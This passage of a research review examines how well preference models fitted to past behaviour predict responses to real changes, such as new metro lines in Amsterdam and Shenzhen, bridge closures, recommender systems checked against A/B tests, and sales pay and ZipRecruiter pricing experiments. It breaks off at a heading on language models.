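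In summer 2018, Amsterdam opened a north–south metro line and changed its bus, tram and existing metro services at the same time (Brands, Dixit and van Oort, 2020, *Impact of a new metro line in Amsterdam*). Dixit and colleagues estimated a route choice model from smart-card records collected before the change and used it to predict passengers' choices afterward. They used a conventional choice model rather than an IRL model, but the same kind of test applies to both.

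The old model predicted about as well as one estimated on data from after the change, at every level of detail the researchers checked. It closely predicted individual choices and how passengers divided between types of transit, but made larger errors for particular routes and sections of the network. Some of these errors came from the researchers' assumptions about which routes passengers would consider, so better estimates of preferences would not have removed them.

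Yet most of the model's estimated weights changed between the two periods. To see how the predictions could still be accurate, suppose that each minute on board first counts 0.10 against a route and each transfer counts 1.0, and that these weights later rise to 0.15 and 1.5. With either set, a transfer is worth making if it saves more than ten minutes. If a route with one extra transfer saves exactly ten minutes, both sets predict that half of passengers will take it. If it saves 20 minutes, the old weights predict 73 percent and the new ones 82 percent.

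In this example, passengers' tastes may not have changed. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues prove that only the ratio of each weight to the size of the random part can be estimated from route data, so passengers may just have become more consistent. But if Amsterdam's weights changed in different proportions, the accurate predictions were probably due in part to offsetting errors. The old weights might then predict poorly under a different policy, such as one that made transfers easier.

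The choice of variables mattered more than the age of the data. When Dixit and colleagues used the same weights for every type of transit, their predictions became much worse. Amsterdam already had metro lines, so they could estimate passengers' preferences for metro travel before the new line opened, which was impossible for BART. Accounting for overlap between routes improved the model's fit to the earlier data but didn't clearly improve its predictions.

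Because smart cards record only people who use public transport, the test covers how passengers chose among transit routes, but not how many people the new line would attract from cars and bicycles.

Buijs, Koch and Dugundji (2021), in *Using neural nets to predict transportation mode choice*, studied the same change with models that predicted which type of transport people would choose. These models did worse when the test trips came from a different version of the network than the training trips, especially in some of the areas that the new line affected. One would expect this from a model that learns patterns of behavior without separating preferences from the available services, but Buijs and colleagues suggest that behavior itself may have changed. Because of this possibility, and because choosing a type of transport is a different decision from choosing a transit route, the two Amsterdam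 studies don't settle which kind of model predicts better after a new line opens.

### Predicting riders on Shenzhen's new subway lines

In *Human-Centric Urban Transit Evaluation and Planning*, Wu, Li and colleagues tested IRL against a real change, the opening of three subway lines with 63 stations in Shenzhen, China, in 2016. They estimated passengers' preferences from data collected before the lines opened, predicted how many people would board at the new stations, and compared the predictions with smart-card records from after the opening.

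The researchers grouped trips that started and ended in the same small areas and treated each group as one traveler. They used IRL to find the rewards that best explained each group's choices of bus and subway lines. They then related those rewards to features such as fare, travel time and number of transfers, which let them assign rewards to lines that did not yet exist.

They compared this approach with a logit model of whole trips and with models that predicted ridership without estimating preferences. The table gives the error as a percentage of actual ridership. Lasso is a form of linear regression that reduces the influence of weak predictors, and a random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

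| Method for using the features | Direct prediction | Logit | IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 43.4 | 36.8 | 48.8 |
| Lasso | 36.7 | 32.1 | 31.3 |
| Random forest | 33.1 | 31.5 | 19.8 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that passengers make a sequence of decisions rather than choosing a whole trip at once. The table only partly supports this. IRL with a random forest was clearly the most accurate of the nine combinations, but IRL with linear regression was the least accurate. The low error therefore depended on the second step as well as on modeling trips as sequences. A random forest also can't extend a trend beyond its training data, so this version might do badly for a line much faster than any existing one.

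The test was easier than a planner's forecast in other ways. The researchers took the demand for trips as given and assumed that the new lines would not change travel times on existing services. They tried several sizes for the small areas, and 250 meters gave the lowest prediction error. If they chose that size for the main comparison for that reason, they partly tuned the model to the ridership it was supposed to predict.

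One new station, ShenWanZhan, attracted only about 20 passengers per half hour, although many taxi trips began nearby both before and after it opened. Predicting this low ridership would require knowing whether taxi passengers would switch to the subway. The model was estimated from data on people already using public transport, which provide little evidence about this.

### Closed bridges and tunnels

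Models can also be tested on closures, where travelers lose a route instead of gaining one. *Vehicle trajectory changes on a closed road network* (2025) tracks commercial vehicles during major repairs on Japan's Hanshin Expressway. Full closures affected travel times more than lane restrictions did, and detours spread well beyond the repair area. The study does not test a forecast, but it summarizes several earlier cases relevant to how well such forecasts work.

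In York, England, Watling and colleagues compared a traffic model's predictions with what drivers did when one bridge closed and another road lost capacity. The model gave reasonable results only if the researchers carefully chose the weight drivers gave to distance relative to time. If they needed data from after the closure to choose that weight, the result was a fit to observed behavior rather than a forecast. Some observed behavior did not fit the model's assumptions whatever weight they chose.

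After a Mississippi River bridge collapsed in 2007 and the crossing later reopened, traffic didn't go back to its earlier pattern, although standard traffic models implied that drivers would return to their old routes. One explanation is that drivers switch routes only when the saving is large enough to notice. Suppose a driver's detour takes 25 minutes, the restored route takes 21, and the driver ignores savings below five minutes. The driver stays on the detour, but would have used the old route if the bridge had never collapsed.

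A route model with fixed rewards can't represent this unless the driver's current habit is part of the situation. Data from an undisturbed network also help little in estimating the threshold, because few drivers have had to change routes. The model could therefore predict the first detours well but fail when the road reopens.

Drivers can also respond in ways that a route model leaves out. When a bridge in Calgary closed for 14 months, many drivers changed their departure times as well as their routes, but few canceled trips or stopped driving. In Oslo, a tunnel that carried 70,000 vehicles a day lost part of its capacity for 14 months, and some drivers moved to public transport or bicycles. A model that assumes the same people will drive at the same times might do well in Calgary outside the busiest hours, but would overestimate traffic in Oslo.

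### Recent models and the tests they have faced

Tran and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found good evidence that learned route models can work on very large networks and fill gaps in incomplete records. They found much less evidence on how well these models predict responses to real interventions or transfer between networks. Their table of representative studies leaves out the Amsterdam and Shenzhen tests, so the evidence is somewhat better than it appears from the table. But each test covered only one network change in one city.

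Most tests of newer models have been easier. According to the review, Liu and colleagues (2025) used IRL to generate daily schedules for kinds of people and circumstances held out of a large travel survey. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that simulated travelers based on language models and given a memory reproduced some of the route switching seen in simplified congestion experiments. Mo and colleagues (2026) found that language models predicted people's transport choices competitively from few examples. The review does not describe any of these studies as checking a forecast against behavior after a real network change.

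Tran and colleagues recommend fitting a model before a toll, closure or new service takes effect, then using it without refitting to predict how travelers will respond. Cities already collect much of the necessary data, and Dixit and colleagues note that researchers can often run such a test at little extra cost.

### When everyone changes route at once

A closure changes travel times on roads that stay open, because diverted drivers slow each other down. Suppose 3,000 drivers must choose between two detours that take 14 and 18 minutes when empty. If each minute still counts 0.3 against a route, the logit formula predicts that 77 percent will take the first. But if every 1,000 drivers on a detour add four minutes to it, the first would then take about 23 minutes and the second about 21. The forecast is inconsistent because it assumes the first detour is four minutes faster, while the traffic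 it predicts would make that detour slower.

A consistent forecast needs travel times and choices that agree with each other. If N drivers choose among routes and t(r) is the time on route r when x(r) drivers use it, the numbers must satisfy

x(r) = N · exp[−0.3 · t(r)] / Σₖ exp[−0.3 · t(k)]

for every route r. In the example, this gives 61 percent on the shorter detour instead of 77 percent, although drivers' preferences are the same in both calculations. A researcher who ignored congestion would see the forecast fail and might wrongly conclude that preferences had changed.

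Using the travel times recorded after the closure avoids this problem, just as rerunning the Boston school forecasts with the actual applicants removed the errors that came from predicting who would apply.

Congestion can also distort the estimated preferences. If drivers avoid a road because it is usually jammed, and the model's travel times don't fully reflect the jams, IRL may wrongly infer that drivers dislike the road itself. The model will still predict routes well until traffic shifts and the road clears. The Google model is open to this error because it used travel times estimated from historical traffic rather than current conditions and could adjust the reward of each link separately.

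### When a navigation app suggests the route

Google's trips came from people using the app's navigation, so the routes partly reflect the app's advice. Suppose drivers would split 60 to 40 between two routes without advice, but 90 percent take the first when the app suggests it. A logit model fitted to those trips treats the app's effect as part of the first route's appeal. If each minute of driving lowers utility by 0.3, the model overestimates that appeal by the equivalent of about six minutes of driving.

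Held-out trips from the same app can't reveal this mistake, because the same advice shaped them. The model may even seem more accurate, since following advice makes drivers more predictable. The error would appear if the app began suggesting the second route, because many drivers would follow the new advice while the model would still predict a strong preference for the first route.

After a closure, this confound could make a forecast look better or worse. An app that sends drivers along the detour the model favors would make the estimated preferences look accurate, while one that spreads traffic across several roads would make them look wrong. Tran and colleagues therefore recommend modeling travelers' preferences separately from their willingness to accept a recommendation. Data from trips made without navigation would help separate the two, although people who drive without an app may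 know the area better. Randomizing which of two similar routes the app suggests would give a less confounded estimate of how much of the choice is the driver's own.

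## Predicting how users respond to a new recommender system

A navigation app influences which available routes drivers take. Recommender systems, which choose the songs, products or videos a website shows each user, have a stronger influence, because people can't click on a recommendation they never see. Launching a new recommender therefore changes users' choice sets, much as Boston's plan changed which schools families could list.

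Most recommenders contain a preference model that estimates how likely each user is to click on or buy each item. Companies fit this model to logs of what users did under the old recommender. To learn how users respond to a new one, they can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. Offline evaluation tries to predict the test result from the logs alone. Large websites run A/B tests routinely, so they can check such predictions far more often than economists can check forecasts of pension reforms.

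### Scoring a recommender on old clicks

The usual method hides some of the clicks in the log and checks whether the recommender can find them. For example, a researcher can hide the last item each user clicked and have the recommender list k items for that user, based on the earlier clicks. The score is

recall@k = hidden items that appear in the top k / all hidden items

According to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), offline evaluation is the dominant approach in recommender research, and most academics cannot run tests on a live system. Recall@20, an offline measure, is 30 percent if users' top 20 recommendations include 300 of 1,000 hidden items.

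The main weakness of such scores is exposure bias: the old recommender determined what users saw, and so what they could click on. Suppose a streaming service has room to recommend one film. The old system showed a comedy on 800 of 1,000 visits and got 80 clicks, and it showed a documentary on the other 200 visits and got 40 clicks. Users were twice as likely to click on the documentary when they saw it. But a new system that always recommends the comedy would match 80 of the 120 logged clicks, a recall of 67 percent, while one that always recommends the documentary would have a recall of 33 percent. If the two groups of visitors were alike, the documentary would get more clicks in an A/B test.

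Exposure bias favors recommenders that resemble the old one or promote items that are already popular. *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric* (Kasalický, Alves and Kordík, 2023) describes a study of the Swiss news site swissinfo.ch in which the recommenders with the best offline scores lost their advantage with real readers. Random recommendations did much better online than their offline scores suggested.

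### Reweighting the clicks

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects for exposure by giving more weight to clicks on items that the new system would show more often than the old one did. Suppose the log covers n visits. On visit i, the old system had information x(i) about the user and showed item a(i). The reward r(i) is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. If π_old and π_new are the probabilities with which each system shows an item, the estimated click rate of the new system is

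(1/n) Σᵢ r(i) · π_new(a(i) | x(i)) / π_old(a(i) | x(i))

In the film example, suppose the new system would show the comedy on 30 percent of visits and the documentary on 70 percent. Each click on the comedy counts as 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 clicks, and each click on the documentary counts as 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The estimated click rate is (80 × 0.375 + 40 × 3.5) / 1,000, or 17 percent, compared with 12 percent for the old system.

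Researchers can use inverse propensity scoring (IPS) to check a recommender's preference model without relying on a second preference model, because IPS does not estimate preferences. It assumes that users respond to an item in the same way whichever system shows it, and it requires a record of how likely the old system was to show each item.

The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019), a study from Spotify, gives the example of an item that the old system showed with probability 0.001 and the new one would show with probability 0.5. Each logged click on that item counts 500 times. In a log of 1,000 visits, about one user would have seen it. If users click on it 20 percent of the time, it should add 10 percentage points to the new system's click rate. But the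 estimate rises by 50 points if that one user clicked and doesn't rise at all if they didn't.

The problem is worse when a system chooses a whole list. There are about 858 billion ways to fill six ranked positions from 100 products, so the old system will rarely have shown the list that the new one would choose. A common remedy is to cap the weights, for example by counting no click more than 100 times. This makes the estimate less noisy but too low, especially when the new system often recommends items the old one rarely showed. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) describes a test at the advertising company Criteo in which the cap had to be below about 100 to keep the noise acceptable, but above 10²³ to guarantee an acceptably small bias.

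Reweighting the log cannot show how users would respond to an item the old system never showed. Suppose the new system would show a newly added film on half of all visits. The log contains no clicks on that film, so the formula treats those visits as if nobody would click. As with the missing constant for BART, more data of the same kind would not help. A company can collect the missing data by sometimes showing items at random, but some users then get worse recommendations.

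### How well corrected scores predict A/B tests

*150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi et al., 2019) reviewed models in use at the travel site Booking.com. It compared new models with ones that had already proved valuable in randomized experiments, and found that better offline performance did not necessarily bring a business gain. Some of these models were classifiers rather than recommenders. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) cited eight studies in which the most accurate model offline was not the most successful with real users, and only three in which offline results were predictive.

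Many of those studies used uncorrected scores. At Criteo, Gilotte and colleagues compared IPS estimates with the results of 39 A/B tests covering hundreds of billions of recommendations. They tried four versions of IPS, all with capped weights. Three also rescaled the estimate to make up for the weight lost to capping. The table shows how closely each version's predicted changes in clicks matched the measured ones, and how many real improvements it missed.

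| Version of IPS | Correlation with A/B tests | Real improvements missed, % |
|---|---|---|
| Capped only | −0.15 (±0.35) | 64 |
| Rescaled once for all visits | 0.24 (±0.18) | 33 |
| Rescaled within groups of similar visits | 0.36 (±0.22) | 28 |
| Rescaled for each visit | 0.49 (±0.13) | 16 |

An example from the study shows why a single rescaling isn't enough. Registered customers make up a tenth of visitors, and a new system raises their average value from 10 to 12. The average for other visitors stays at 1, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If capping removes 30 percent of the weight on registered customers and none on the others, rescaling all visitors' weights by the same factor gives an estimate of 1.8, which is lower than the old system's average of 1.9.

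Even the best version accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the A/B results. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the A/B tests, which no offline method could predict.

Gruson and colleagues compared offline scores with A/B tests of 12 recommenders that chose from about 200 playlists. Their best version of IPS ordered 54 of the 66 pairs correctly, compared with 44 for their worst version and an expected 33 by chance. It also put the two best recommenders in the top two places, but in reverse order. It was much less accurate about the size of the gains. It predicted that the best recommender would get 2.6 times as many plays per recommendation as the baseline, but the actual figure was about 1.6. The researchers also knew the A/B results when they compared versions of IPS, so the best version may do less well on new recommenders.

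A log of randomly ordered recommendations should be the best data for this purpose, but Spotify's contained only 6,285 sessions. Scores from it ordered 46 pairs correctly, which was not significantly better than chance.

### High agreement without a correction

Amazon's results are the most favorable, although its best scores did not correct for exposure. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, studied 114 pairs of search-ranking models. To find the better model in each pair, they showed real shoppers a single list that merged the two models' rankings and measured which model led to more purchases.

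Their best offline scores included a measure called discounted cumulative gain, which gives more credit for placing purchased products near the top:

DCG = Σⱼ purchases(j) / log₂(1 + j)

where j is the position in the list. A purchase counts as 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. The normalized version divides this by the highest score possible for that search. It picked the better model in up to 94 percent of all pairs, and in 97 percent of the 101 pairs with a clear difference in purchases.

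Scores based on purchase probabilities, which the researchers had corrected for exposure, were right only 62 to 78 percent of the time. The two kinds of score measure different things, so this doesn't show that corrections are harmful. Corrected scores reflect how often a product sells when shoppers see it, while the online test counted total units sold, which is closer to what the uncorrected scores measure. Search may also be an easier case than recommendation because shoppers have already typed what they want.

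Uncorrected scores did badly in a smaller comparison. Kasalický and colleagues tested five recommenders at each of five businesses, including a pet store and a video-streaming service. Standard recall identified the recommender with the most clicks 12.9 percent of the time, worse than the 20 percent expected from choosing at random. The best alternative, which hid only clicks that came after the ones the recommender could use and gave less credit for finding popular items, was right 34.3 percent of the time. But the researchers chose it from 42 versions using the same five businesses, so it would probably do less well elsewhere.

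### Clicks, purchases and loyalty

An offline score can predict one kind of behavior well and another badly. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) reports that offline scores were very good at predicting how past changes had affected clicks, but poor at predicting how often users saved an image. Saves were the outcome Pinterest mainly used to judge changes.

*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) reports a test of five settings of a single recommender at the German retailer OTTO, covering about 26.5 million recommendations. A 1 percent rise in recall@20 went with a 0.9 percent rise in the click rate and a 0.2 percent fall in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. The retailer still sold more units overall. A company that cared mainly about purchases per click would have drawn the wrong conclusion from recall alone.

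*On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2023) used a week-long test with over 40 million users of a short-video platform. For the new ranking system, the correlation between a corrected DCG score and daily results on the main feed was 0.91 for deliberate responses such as likes, but only 0.17 for signals such as watching a video to the end. On a second feed, the correlations were 0.49 for deliberate responses and 0.88 for the other signals. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few days. They also show only whether the score rises and falls with daily activity, not whether it identifies the better of two systems.

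To test that, the researchers examined 20 statistically significant improvements, and the offline scores correctly predicted the direction of each one. But all 20 came from four outcomes on five days of a single experiment. The new system was better in every case, so a rule that always favored it would also have been right every time.

The accuracy of offline predictions can also depend on the user. Peska and Vojtas (2018), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, tested 12 recommenders at a Czech travel agency. Recommenders with better offline rankings tended to get more clicks from new visitors, but fewer from people who had already viewed 16 or more tours. Peska and Vojtas suggest that experienced visitors had already seen the obvious choices. In *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017), offline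 scores were higher for anonymous users, but live results were higher for registered users.

None of these comparisons measured whether users were still on the site months later. Simple IPS is poorly suited to predicting this because it treats each visit separately. If a misleading headline gets a click today but drives the reader away next month, the formula counts only the click. Jeunen and colleagues mention retention as a subject for future research.

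### Small changes are easier to predict

IPS is most reliable when the old and new systems often show the same items, because few clicks then need large weights. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) shows this by using the same kind of weighting to make A/B tests more precise. The method greatly reduced errors when the two systems were similar, but did not help when they had no useful overlap.

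Several of the encouraging results come from modest changes. The short-video test changed how the platform ranked videos but not which videos it considered, Spotify's recommenders all chose from the same small set of playlists, and OTTO's five groups all used the same model. These results provide little evidence about how well predictions would work for a recommender that promotes a new kind of content.

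*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 recommenders on simulated users in six environments. Offline scores were correlated with simulated online performance, but as scores rose, further increases brought smaller online gains. Which recommender did best also depended on how much data was available at the start. Real users may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that online performance will keep improving at the same rate as offline scores rise.

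The evaluation method can matter as much as the recommender being evaluated. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) compares scores from sparse logs, which record users' reactions to few items, with scores from much more complete data. How well the two agreed depended strongly on the dataset and the details of the evaluation.

### Which systems companies test and which results they publish

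Companies use offline scores to decide what to test, so the published comparisons mostly leave out systems that scored badly. Spotify's researchers describe testing about 200 ideas a week offline, of which about five reach an A/B test. If offline scores and online results both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.7 across all 200 ideas, the correlation among the five with the highest offline scores would be only about 0.3. Offline evaluation could therefore be useful for rejecting bad ideas even if it appears weak at ranking the ones that reach an A/B test.

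Screening also hides mistakes, because a good system that scores badly offline never reaches the A/B test that could have shown it was an improvement. Criteo estimates that its best method misses 16 percent of improvements, but that figure covers only systems that reached a test. The rate among all the ideas its engineers had could be higher.

Publication may bias the evidence in the other direction, because companies decide which comparisons to release and may prefer those in which their own methods work. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) points out that outsiders can't verify A/B results from proprietary systems. Nobody outside these companies can tell which bias is larger, so the average published correlation is not a reliable estimate of how well offline evaluation usually works.

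A/B tests can also be misleading. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, notes that competing recommenders usually learn from the same pool of data. If one recommends unfamiliar songs and the other learns from the clicks, the second benefits without recommending unfamiliar songs itself. It may then do worse once it runs alone, because it no longer gets that data.

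Peska and Vojtas avoided the screening problem by testing some of the worst of their 800 candidates as well as the best. This gave them a wider range of offline scores, but the test produced only 928 clicks. They then used the results to predict which of the 800 would get the most clicks, and ran a second A/B test with the predicted winners. Users clicked on 0.69 percent of the items these recommended, compared with 0.64 percent for the best recommender from the first test, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

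## Setting pay and prices from estimated preferences, then testing them

Peska and Vojtas used their own predictions to pick new recommenders and then tested them. This was a harder task than most of the earlier ones, where the new conditions usually came from a government, an employer or a storm. When researchers instead search for the conditions with the best predicted outcome, they tend to find policies whose benefits the model overestimates.

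Suppose ten prices would each earn a firm $40 per customer. A model's estimates of these earnings are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $3. The highest of the ten estimates will average about $44.60, so a firm that chooses the price with the highest estimate should expect to earn about $4.60 less per customer than the model predicted.

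### Paying salespeople without quotas

In a 2011 study, Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair analyzed how a large American contact-lens manufacturer paid its salespeople. The firm then adopted a version of the pay plan they suggested. Under the old plan, salespeople received a salary and a commission on sales between a quota and a ceiling. The sales count restarted every quarter, and the firm could change a person's quota based on past sales.

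The salespeople promoted the lenses to doctors. The firm could track their visits but not their effort, since someone could check in with the receptionist and leave. Daljord, Misra and Nair (2015), in *Homogenous Contracts for Heterogeneous Agents*, restate the model that Misra and Nair used to infer it. A salesperson's utility in a month is

u = E[W] − r · var[W] − d · e² / 2

where W is pay, e is effort, r is the dislike of risky pay and d sets the cost of effort. Effort raises expected sales q. Leaving out the option to quit, the value of being in month m of the quarter, with sales of Q so far and a quota of a, is

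V(Q, a, m) = maxₑ { u + ρ · E[V(Q + q, a, m + 1)] }

where ρ is the weight on the future. After the last month of the quarter, Q returns to zero and the firm may set a new quota. This is the same kind of calculation as in the retirement models, except that the person chooses how hard to work as well as whether to stay.

The old plan could discourage effort. Suppose the quota is $300,000 and the ceiling is $400,000. With a month left in the quarter, a salesperson who has sold $100,000 has little chance of earning a commission, and one who has already sold $400,000 can't earn any more. Both do best to save their effort for the next quarter.

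Misra and Nair estimated effort from how sales changed as a salesperson approached the quota or ceiling. They could attribute these changes to effort because demand for lenses was hardly seasonal and prices were stable. They then found the values of d and r that made this pattern of effort the best choice for each salesperson.

A commission on every sale removes the reason to hold back. If monthly sales are h + k · e plus random variation, and the commission rate is β, one more unit of effort earns β · k and costs d · e. The best level of effort is therefore

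e = β · k / d

in every month, however much the person has already sold.

The firm introduced a plan without quotas at the start of 2009. Rigoglioso (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that revenue rose by 9 percent, or about $1 million a month. Chicago Booth's *Why Your Sales Force Needs Smarter Incentives* adds that the firm had modified the researchers' plan before using it. Pathak and Shi write that Misra and Nair reported outcomes matching the model's predictions.

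This is encouraging, but neither article mentions a group of salespeople who stayed on the old plan. If there was none, the 9 percent could include the effects of anything else that changed in 2009. The recession probably reduced sales, in which case the plan's true effect was larger. The figure is for revenue, and the firm's profit also depends on how much more it paid in commissions.

### A bolder plan from the same estimates

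Daljord and colleagues later used Misra and Nair's estimates to ask which salespeople the firm should keep. They simulated a plan in which all 58 salespeople in one division had the same commission rate but could have different salaries. A high rate motivates people but makes their pay riskier, so the firm has to offer higher salaries to keep those who dislike risk or whose sales vary a lot.

With everyone employed, the best common rate was about 0.5 percent and the firm's profit was $55.8 million. The researchers scaled these figures to protect confidentiality. Letting seven people go raised the best rate to about 0.9 percent and profit to $59.2 million. One of the seven ranked in the top tenth for both expected sales and profit under individually tailored pay, but had the most variable sales in the firm.

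The data provide much less evidence about this plan than about removing quotas. Daljord and colleagues could estimate only an upper limit on the value of each person's outside opportunities, because their data did not cover hiring and firing. They also had to assume how much a territory would sell without a salesperson, which they set in the main simulations at 95 percent of what it would sell with a salesperson who made no effort. They report broadly similar results under other assumptions, but they do not report a trial of the plan. The success of the 2009 reform is therefore little reason to dismiss a top seller.

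### Larger bonuses in Turkey

In a newer field test, *The Comprehensive Effects of Sales Force Management* (Chung, Kim and Park, 2020) estimated a dynamic model of effort and decisions to quit for a multinational firm's sales force in Turkey, then simulated several changes to pay and training. In the simulations, raising salaries by 5 to 15 percent made people less likely to leave, but reduced average productivity because more weak performers stayed. Raising bonuses by the same percentages kept fewer people but increased productivity.

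At the start of 2018, the firm used these results to justify raising bonuses by 20 percent, somewhat more than the largest increase in the main simulations. Chung and colleagues compared the model's predictions with actual sales and departures, and concluded that the model was accurate. But a model can accurately predict sales under a new bonus and still be wrong about how much the bonus increased them. Similarly, the PROGRESA model predicted attendance under the subsidy better than it predicted the subsidy's effect. Randomly giving only some salespeople the larger bonus would have tested the predicted effect directly.

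The Turkish bonuses depended on meeting a quota, the feature that the contact-lens firm had dropped. *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?* also found benefits from such bonuses at another company, where they helped weak performers stay on track for their annual quotas. The results may differ because of the details of the plans or the people working under them. A firm that copied the contact-lens firm's successful plan could have reduced its own sales.

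### Testing new prices at ZipRecruiter

*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) provides a stronger test because ZipRecruiter, an online recruiting firm, randomized prices both before and after the researchers made their recommendations. They worked with the firm in 2015, when it charged small employers $99 a month. In the first experiment, 7,867 prospective customers each saw one of ten prices between $19 and $399.

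Dubé and Misra estimated a logit model in which the measured value of buying at price p is a + b · p and the value of not buying is zero. The term a is the service's appeal before accounting for price, and b, normally negative, is the customer's sensitivity to price. Both depended on 133 variables built from what customers had told the firm about themselves and their vacancies. The researchers estimated 100 versions of the model on reweighted data and averaged the predictions so that the recommended prices would reflect uncertainty in the estimates.

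Serving another customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the price with the highest expected revenue was also the most profitable. If all customers were charged the same price, the best was $327, with expected revenue of $39.01 per prospective customer, compared with $25.09 at $99. The firm chose to test $249 instead, which its managers thought customers would accept more readily. The model implied that this price would earn almost as much as $327. A rough calculation that included revenue from later months also produced a lower best price, $261.

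The second experiment compared $99, $249 and personalized prices of up to $499. The table gives first-month revenue per prospective customer, in dollars, with the approximate 95 percent margin of error for the actual figures.

| Price | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| $99 | 25.50 | 22.57 (±2.2) |
| $249 | 38.37 | 37.79 (±4.6) |
| Personalized | 41.05 | 41.59 (±4.1) |

The predictions for the two new policies were within a dollar of the results. The model was less accurate at the old price, so it underestimated the gain from switching. Moving from $99 to $249 raised revenue by 67 percent, compared with a predicted 50 percent.

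But $249 was one of the ten prices in the first experiment, so ZipRecruiter could have forecast revenue at that price without a model. About 17 percent of customers had bought at $249, which gives roughly $42 per prospective customer. The model's forecast was closer to the actual $37.79, probably because it used the results at all ten prices to smooth out chance variation. At $99, the simple forecast of about $24 was closer than the model's. The differences are small enough that chance could explain either result.

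The experiment therefore confirmed that the firm had been charging too little, but did not test whether $327 was the best price. According to the model, revenue hardly changes between $249 and $327, so the firm has little to lose from choosing the wrong one, and it would take a very large experiment to find out which is better.

### Where the personalized prices came from

The personalized prices show more clearly how optimization can push a model beyond its data. If P is the probability of buying, setting the derivative of p · P to zero gives the best price for a customer with known a and b:

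p = 1 / [−b · (1 − P)]

P also depends on the price, but for a given a, the best price is inversely proportional to the size of b. If a is 0, the best price is about $256 when b is −0.005 and about $2,557 when b is −0.0005. So if the estimate understates customers' price sensitivity by a factor of ten, the recommended price will be ten times too high.

Averaging over many versions of the model may not prevent this. A few versions in which a customer barely notices the price can dominate the average, because they predict enormous revenue at very high prices. In about 6 percent of the estimates, customers appeared to prefer higher prices, and Dubé and Misra replaced those values with slightly negative ones before calculating the best prices.

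The recommended prices ranged from $126 to $6,292. About a quarter were above $399, the highest price in the first experiment. ZipRecruiter's managers were unwilling to charge more than $499, partly because higher prices were so far outside the data and partly because they might annoy customers.

The model predicted that personalized prices would earn $7.56 more per prospective customer than a single price of $327, but only $3.20 more with the cap. More than half of the predicted gain therefore depended on prices above the cap, which nobody tried. In the second experiment, the capped prices earned $3.80 more than a single price of $249, but this difference could plausibly be due to chance.

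Revenue also can't show whether the model was right about the effect on customers. Dubé and Misra calculated that uncapped personalized prices would reduce customers' total surplus (what the service is worth to them minus what they pay) by 25 percent compared with a single price of $327, although 63 percent of customers would pay less. The firm could observe who bought at each price, but not how much more each buyer would have been willing to pay.

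### A cheaper plan for Indian teachers

In a study published in 2012, Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan tested a model of teacher attendance and then recommended a policy without running a trial of it. They evaluated an experiment in India that tied some teachers' pay to their attendance. They estimated the model using the teachers who received the incentive, and it predicted attendance in the control group well. But they also used the control group to help choose between versions of the model, which weakens the test.

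They then used the model to design a cheaper incentive plan. The experiment could not test this plan because, as Todd and Wolpin point out, it had only one treatment. The control group, which had no incentive, provided a useful check on how strongly teachers responded to money, but not on how they would respond to a different payment schedule. The proposed redesign of PROGRESA was untested for the same reason.

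### How far the recommendations went beyond the data

The table compares what researchers had observed when they estimated each model, what the model recommended and what happened next.

| Case | Conditions in the data | Policy from the model | Policy tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact-lens sales force | Commission only between a quota and a ceiling | No quotas | No quotas, with changes to the suggested plan |
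| Turkish sales force | Existing bonuses | Larger bonuses, with simulated rises of 5–15% | Bonuses 20% higher |
| ZipRecruiter, single price | $19 to $399 | $327 | $249 |
| ZipRecruiter, personalized prices | $19 to $399 | $126 to $6,292 | Up to $499 |
| Indian teachers | One incentive plan | A cheaper plan | None |

Removing quotas changed the rules a lot but changed salespeople's incentives less. Under the old plan, salespeople between the quota and the ceiling already earned a commission on each additional sale, so the data showed how they responded to that incentive. The new plan extended it to everyone. The main risk was that quotas also motivated people in ways the model left out, for example by giving them a goal.

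ZipRecruiter's single price was the easiest test, since it repeated a price the firm already had data on. Its personalized prices could fall outside the tested range, but the cap kept them within $100 of it. In both cases, managers moved the policy closer to familiar conditions before trying it. This was sensible, and it probably also made the model's predictions more accurate than they would have been for the uncapped prices.

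The three companies' trials all went well, but as with the recommender tests, companies may have been more willing to publish successes than failures. Dubé and Misra cite only two earlier field tests of this kind, one by Misra and Nair and one of minimum prices in Yahoo's advertising auctions, so even a few unpublished failures would noticeably lower the success rate.

A company could test a more distant recommendation without applying it to everyone. ZipRecruiter could have offered a small random group of customers the uncapped prices its model recommended. If customers offered $2,000 almost never bought, the firm would have learned that the model underestimated their sensitivity to price. It would have lost a few subscriptions and perhaps some goodwill.

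## Optimizing language models against estimated human preferences

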